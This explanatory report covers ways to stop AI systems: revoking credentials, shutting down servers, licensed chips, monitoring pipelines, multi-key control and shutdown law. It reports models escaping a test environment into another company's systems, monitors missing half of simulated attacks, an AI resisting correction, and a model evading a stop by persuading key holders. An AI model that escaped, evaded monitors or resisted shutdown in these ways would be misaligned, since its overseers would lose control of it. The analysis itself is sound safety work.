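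A company also can't connect agents it doesn't know about. MuleSoft cites a survey in which fewer than half of 306 heads of information security could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft has an interest in this result because it sells a remedy, but the figure is believable given how quickly an employee can now set up an agent.

Tokens, the temporary passes that programs receive after logging in, cause a further delay. Okta, which sells login systems, explains that an administrator who wants to stop an agent has to disable three separate records by hand. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If a token lasts an hour and the agent pays an invoice every ten seconds, it could make up to 360 more payments after the administrator thought it had stopped. The stop procedure should therefore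 include revoking existing tokens, and tokens should be short-lived in case someone forgets to revoke them.

### Servers and electricity

A large AI system runs on many servers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull," as Axios puts it. Switching off a server halts whatever runs on it, but an operator has to know which servers to switch off.

If an agent's copies double every ten minutes and people take an hour to order a stop, one copy will have become 64. If operators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, they have only a 53% chance of finding all 64. A single missed copy that kept doubling would become 64 again within another hour. These numbers are invented, but they show why a stop tied to the agent's credentials scales better than one that requires finding every copy, and why an hour may be too long to wait.

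Cutting the electricity to a whole data centre would avoid the need to search for copies of the AI within that building. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American authorities couldn't legally do this quickly. Data centres are also hard to switch off from outside because they have backup generators, which are there because customers pay for computers that never stop. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power.

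Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a middle range of cases, where the AI is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that people can identify. Even then, they consider cutting power from the grid a weak backstop. If the company running the AI refused to stop it, they think a court order would be more realistic than a power cut.

### Chips that need a licence

The most ambitious place for a module is inside the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip in data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had approved, up-to-date software and, where required, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The main aim was to enforce export controls, but withholding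 the licence would also stop any AI running on the chip.

Chips from leading firms already have many of the necessary features, which phones use to block unauthorised apps. But these features generally don't have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop what is missing in 18 months to four years.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design. Instead of one security module, each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would perform some simple step that the chip can't do without, such as directing data left or right. A block works as follows:

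1. It starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on.
2. It generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its step and the chip no longer works properly.

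The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence, as in the robot's "resume" check, and the blocks contain no secrets that a thief could read.

Petrie chose to have the chip stop when it receives no signal, because an "off" signal can't be sent reliably to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. Attackers normally need only one weakness, but with so many blocks they would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic around them. One block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

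This stop can be slow. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt a healthy data centre, but an AI that people wanted to stop could also keep running for days. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* argues for small increments, so that an authority can turn a model off by not renewing its licence. Shorter licences require many more signatures. With 1,000 blocks in each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, the authoriser would sign about 23,000 licences a second. If each licence lasted one minute, it would sign about 17 million a second.

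A chip's licence also covers every program running on it. If the purchasing agent shares a data centre with a hospital's booking system, withholding the licences stops both. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a chip without a valid licence runs at reduced capacity. This would keep the hospital's system running, but it might keep the agent running too.

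*How to not build AGI* describes two other controls that bear more directly on copying. A chip could be built to work only in an approved location, or to connect only to other chips on a fixed list. The fixed list would limit how many chips an AI could spread across, and it would work before anyone noticed a problem. It wouldn't stop a copy small enough to run on chips without such controls.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes such controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes its view that a hard-wired kill switch is "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The objection has some force, because anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could license any chip, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys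 for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. CNAS argues that licences don't require secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

Even supporters of chip controls have distanced themselves from a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends an American bill that would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, but stresses that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch. So the licensed chip remains mostly a proposal, and any method of stopping an AI in 2027 will have to act on its tools, credentials or servers.

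### How quickly a developer can stop its own models

In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded at the server level. It immediately paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

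OpenAI also set up a faster routine for future trouble. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

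The default is sensible, because doubt leads to a pause. But the two periods add up to an hour, and an agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that time. OpenAI told Axios that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for people. Monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use, according to OpenAI, so monitoring $100 million worth of model use would cost about $20 million.

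MuleSoft, by contrast, quarantines an agent only after a person has reviewed the flags, because it thinks a person should decide whether to stop an agent. This is probably fine for a customer-service agent that has started to give odd answers. But if a model can break into other computers, pausing it too late does far more harm than pausing it unnecessarily.

An automatic stop depends on an alarm to trigger it, and alarms can miss attacks. Axios reports a test of the monitoring at Anthropic, another leading developer, that used 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. The monitors caught eight of the attacks in every trial and never caught 20 of them. These figures come from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, since replaced by newer models, so today's rates may be quite different. But even an instant shutdown triggered by these alarms would have missed the 20 undetected attacks. People therefore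 still need a way to send the same stop when no alarm goes off.

### An AI that runs under encryption

All these stops leave a copy of the AI intact somewhere, even if only on a disk. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would make the copies useless. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Developers would train and run the AI entirely in encrypted form, so it couldn't read its inputs or produce readable outputs without a key.

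The key would be split into *n* shares, any *m* of which are enough to use it, and the shares would be given secretly to different custodians. The custodians would monitor the AI's inputs and outputs. If they noticed bad behaviour, they would destroy at least *n* − *m* + 1 shares, leaving too few to use the key. This would stop the AI permanently, whereas the robot's stop codes include a "resume". With nine custodians and a threshold of five, five would have to destroy their shares. With a threshold of seven, three would be enough, but three careless custodians could also lose the AI for good.

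The scheme deals with successors better than any stop mechanism at a server, since a thief who took a copy would get only encrypted numbers. But its proposer admits that it would require so much computation that the AI couldn't compete with ordinary ones. If encryption made an AI 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours. Passing every question and answer through the custodians' shares and filters would slow it further.

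Commenters on the forum objected that the custodians have to read the AI's decrypted output to judge its behaviour, which makes them the weakest part of the system. One commenter argued that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing, and that the switch had never been the weak part. The proposer agreed about the people but replied that a physical switch does nothing about stolen copies. Both seem right. The encryption would protect against theft, but no developer would accept its drawbacks while rivals ran their models unencrypted, and the custodians would still be as open to persuasion as a shift supervisor with a transmitter.

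## Who should hold the codes, and what does the law require?

In the warehouse, the shift supervisor holds the codes on behalf of the robot's owner. The manufacturer or a government agency could hold them instead, or the robot could have a stop button that any passer-by can press. Whoever can stop the robot might fail to do so when necessary, or might stop it without good reason.

| Holder | Why a needed stop may never come | Why a needless stop may come |
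|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Doesn't know about the button, or leaves it to someone else | Pranks and misunderstandings |
| Owner | Loses money whenever the robot stands still | Staff mistakes, mostly at the owner's own expense |
| Manufacturer | Can't see the warehouse, and may not want to admit a fault | One error or stolen key can halt every robot it has sold |
| State | Learns of the danger late and has no direct access | Excessive caution or political pressure, across a whole industry |

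### Bystanders and owners

A bystander is often the person closest to the danger but may do nothing. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the foot of a station escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Other riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

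The opposite error is common on trains. One British operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. On current trains, an alarm pulled between stations only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop. That prevents a prankster from stranding a train in a tunnel, but passengers may think nobody has noticed. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage. They saw no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track.

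The warehouse robot should have a bystander button on its body, wired directly to the motor relay. The button needs no secured code, because a person has to stand next to the robot to press it, and it stops only that robot. It should light up when pressed, because someone who sees no response may try something more dangerous. The purchasing agent in the data centre has no body for a button, so a supplier who notices it paying the same invoice repeatedly can only contact the owner.

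It makes sense for the owner to hold the ordinary codes. Its staff can see the robot and know what it is carrying, and the cost of a needless stop falls mainly on the business that made the mistake. But there are two main reasons to give someone else a way to stop the robot too. The owner profits from keeping it running, while an injured worker or a neighbour bears much of the harm if it should have stopped. And an owner who is deliberately using the robot to hurt people won't send the code.

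### Manufacturers and governments

A manufacturer may be the first to discover a fault that affects every robot of a given model, and it can act on all of them at once. Perez gives the example of the 2023 recall of two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla carried it out by sending the cars new software remotely. The software added warnings and limits meant to keep drivers attentive, and no car had to come off the road.

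The same reach makes a mistake expensive. If each false stop costs $50 in delay, a manufacturer that wrongly halts 50,000 robots causes $2.5 million in losses. Someone who stole the manufacturer's key could demand a ransom from all its customers.

Governments can stop a whole class of machines even when every manufacturer and owner would rather keep them running. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the model within days, before anyone had established the cause. This was a good use of state power because the evidence pointed to a fault that every 737 MAX might share.

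A broad stop can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous, and the department issued a second one to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

An order can also cut off users it doesn't cover. A US order barred only foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models in June 2026. According to Perez, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

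A government that held stop codes for every AI system could switch off the ones its critics use without explaining itself to anyone. It therefore seems better for the state to order a stop than to hold the codes. An order takes longer, but it leaves a document that a court can review, and someone outside the government has to carry it out.

### Three keys out of five

Several people can share authority over the module. Suppose five people each have a signing key: the shift supervisor, the site's safety officer, a manager at the owner's head office, an engineer at the manufacturer and an independent inspector. The module stores the five matching public keys and carries out a command only if it receives valid signatures from at least three holders.

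Suppose a thief steals each key with probability 5%, and the thefts are independent. The thief gains control with three or more keys:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- All five: 0.05⁵, which is negligible

The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. Now suppose each holder is unreachable with probability 10%, again independently. The command fails if three or more are unreachable, and the same calculation gives about 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single holder. The scheme is better than a single key on both counts, but changing the number of keys required improves one figure at the expense of the other.

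| Keys required out of five | Chance that a thief has enough | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Stopping and restarting should use different rows of this table, because a false restart is more dangerous than a false stop, and a failed stop is more dangerous than a failed restart.

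Suppose a thief with enough keys causes 100 false stops at $50 each before someone replaces the keys, and the robot needs one real emergency stop in that time. If a failure to stop costs $1 million, the expected loss is about $1,140 when a stop takes one key, $570 when it takes two and $8,570 when it takes three. This slightly favors two keys over one, but the calculation leaves out time. A robot heading for a ladder reaches it within seconds, long before the supervisor can get a second signature. One key should therefore be enough to stop a single robot, and "resume" should take three. Stopping the manufacturer's whole fleet could take two, since a false stop would cost far more.

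This arrangement also makes it harder for the core to avoid a stop by persuading the key holders. Suppose it has a 20% chance of persuading each holder to leave it running. If a stop requires three of the five keys, the core has to persuade only three holders, and it succeeds about 5.8% of the time. If any one key is enough, it has to persuade all five, which happens about 0.03% of the time. In practice that last figure would be higher, because an argument that convinces one holder will probably convince others.

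The other figures also depend on the holders being independent. A 1% chance that a network failure cuts off all five holders at once raises the three-key scheme's failure rate from 0.86% to about 1.8%. A 1% chance that someone steals all five keys from the company that made the transmitters raises the thief's chance of control from 0.12% to 1.1%. The holders should therefore use different equipment and work for different organisations, which is more useful than adding a sixth key.

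If any one holder can stop the robot, a holder with a grievance can stop it repeatedly, so the other holders need a way to remove that person's key. Removal should take at least three signatures, because otherwise a thief could remove the honest holders' keys one at a time.

### The Pentagon and a supplier that can intervene

A supplier that holds a stop key has power over its customer. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how seriously a customer can take that power, although Anthropic supplied its Claude models under contract, with no separate stop module.

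Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic's terms for national-security customers prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

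The government argued in court that it couldn't rely on a company that, in the words of Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), "might pull the plug at any time" because of its ideological views. At the same time, the administration was looking for ways to use Anthropic's newest model against cyber threats.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. The department needed only sufficient grounds to see a risk, not proof that Anthropic would ever interfere with a military system. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, criticised the ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)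 argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

A federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite result in August, finding a parallel designation unlawful. The two cases rest on different laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), so one ruling doesn't cancel the other.

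The dispute complicates the two-part design's rule that any one key can stop the machine. If the supplier holds one of the five keys, it can halt an army's robots in the middle of an operation. A military customer will probably insist on holding every key. The supplier would then have no stop code, but it would still influence the core because it trains each new version. Nobody outside the army could stop the robots if the army misused them, and Anthropic's two prohibitions were meant to prevent misuse. Dividing the keys differently cannot settle whether the supplier or the customer should have the final say on misuse.

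The stakes are lower in a warehouse, and a compromise looks workable. The manufacturer could hold one of the keys for "resume" but no stop key that works alone. If it discovered a dangerous fault, it would need a second key holder, such as the inspector, to help halt the fleet.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

The best available evidence on who stops AI systems in practice comes from Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. Perez set the classification scheme beforehand and resolved disagreements through preset rules and personal review. Removing 187 cases in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

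In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private institution's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez also asked what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use. The technology itself was missing in only 126, and a device like the fixed module would apply to these cases.

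This pattern reverses for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision and are the kind a fixed module is meant for. Among these, the technology was missing in 30 cases and the authority in five. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots. This breakdown was not among the hypotheses Perez registered in advance, and the numbers are small, but many such machines appear to have lacked an adequate stop mechanism.

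The 80% figure should be read with some care, because a stop that prevented an accident is less likely to be reported and the database probably misses many successful stops. Perez also doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop.

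The classification is uncertain too. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and found that five needed correcting. The split between missing authority and missing technology also depends heavily on a rule that classed deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap.

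The study provides little evidence about AI that resists being stopped. It found only two such cases: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Only about 10% of the incidents involved agentic systems, half the incidents in the database date from 2024 or earlier, and the data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

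### Stop buttons in European and Korean law

Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain binding stop requirements. Three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a licence. The survey leaves out laws, such as vehicle codes, on older activities that now involve AI, so physical machines are probably better covered than the count suggests.

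The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring something like a fixed module. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in employment and education. The provider must enable the people overseeing such a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act's preamble says these systems should also have built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override. A relay that the learning core can't reach would meet that description, but it would hardly be enough to train the core to stop when asked.

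Article 26(5) requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. But Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to shut a system down directly. Authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, but that is slower. The duties can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. If a firm puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, the law treats that firm as the provider, even though the original developer may still run the model.

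South Korea gives the state a more direct role. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. A company that ignored the recommendation might then argue that it had good cause not to obey an order to activate the function, because it had none. The power to give that order is also spread across the whole central government, so some agency will probably act, but nobody is clearly responsible if none does. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency.

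### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable law, but a House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

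The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

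Three of these require no deaths or damage, so the government could act on a warning sign. This fits the idea that a core that tries to interfere with its module should be taken out of service even if it fails.

The bill also makes it easier to stop an AI system than to contest the stop. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year, but just over a third of the daily revenue of one that takes in $20 billion.

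The bill's largest gap is that it does not count an event during "red-teaming or other structured testing" as a covered incident. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes. The bill might therefore not have applied to the event that prompted it. Some exemption is sensible, since developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a sealed test environment, but it should end when the system escapes that environment.

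The government would also still depend on the company, because the Secretary could order a shutdown but not carry it out directly. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) treats this reliance on profit-driven firms as a weakness. It is a weakness if a company refuses or has lost control of its model, but it also keeps the government from secretly switching systems off.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

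### Perez's proposals

Perez would go further than the bill because no single company controls everything an AI agent runs on. Each company that controls part of the system would have to maintain a way to stop its part. These companies would agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use. In an emergency, the responsible agency could also give orders to cloud providers, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

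Power over that infrastructure could do great harm in the wrong hands, so Perez attaches conditions. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons, and set out what must happen before operation resumes. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review. The Kill Switch Act sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

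Justifying a stop also requires evidence that it is necessary, and the developer usually has most of that evidence. Perez therefore wants outside evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect models and the developer's tests. Under this proposal, if a hospital or bank that uses an AI system reported credible evidence of danger, European authorities would have to evaluate the evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. In the warehouse, the owner could prompt an investigation by reporting a log of near misses, even if the manufacturer saw no problem.

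The remaining proposals assume that some stops will fail:

- Equipment that an AI agent controls would have a clearly marked manual stop, which anyone present could use without a password or training.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI.
- Some irreversible actions would take effect only after a delay.
- Essential records would have copies that the agent can't reach.

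The delay would be especially useful for the purchasing agent. If each payment waits an hour before leaving the bank, the company can stop the agent and then cancel the last hour's payments. Every supplier would get paid an hour later, but few would notice. A delay would be useless for the warehouse robot's wheels, where the manual stop matters more.

One of these proposals, that government orders expire, needs adapting to the fixed module. If an order expires after, say, seven days, the robot shouldn't start moving by itself on the eighth. The expiry should only remove the legal ban. Three of the five key holders would still have to inspect the robot and sign "resume", and they could leave it switched off if they thought the government had been right.
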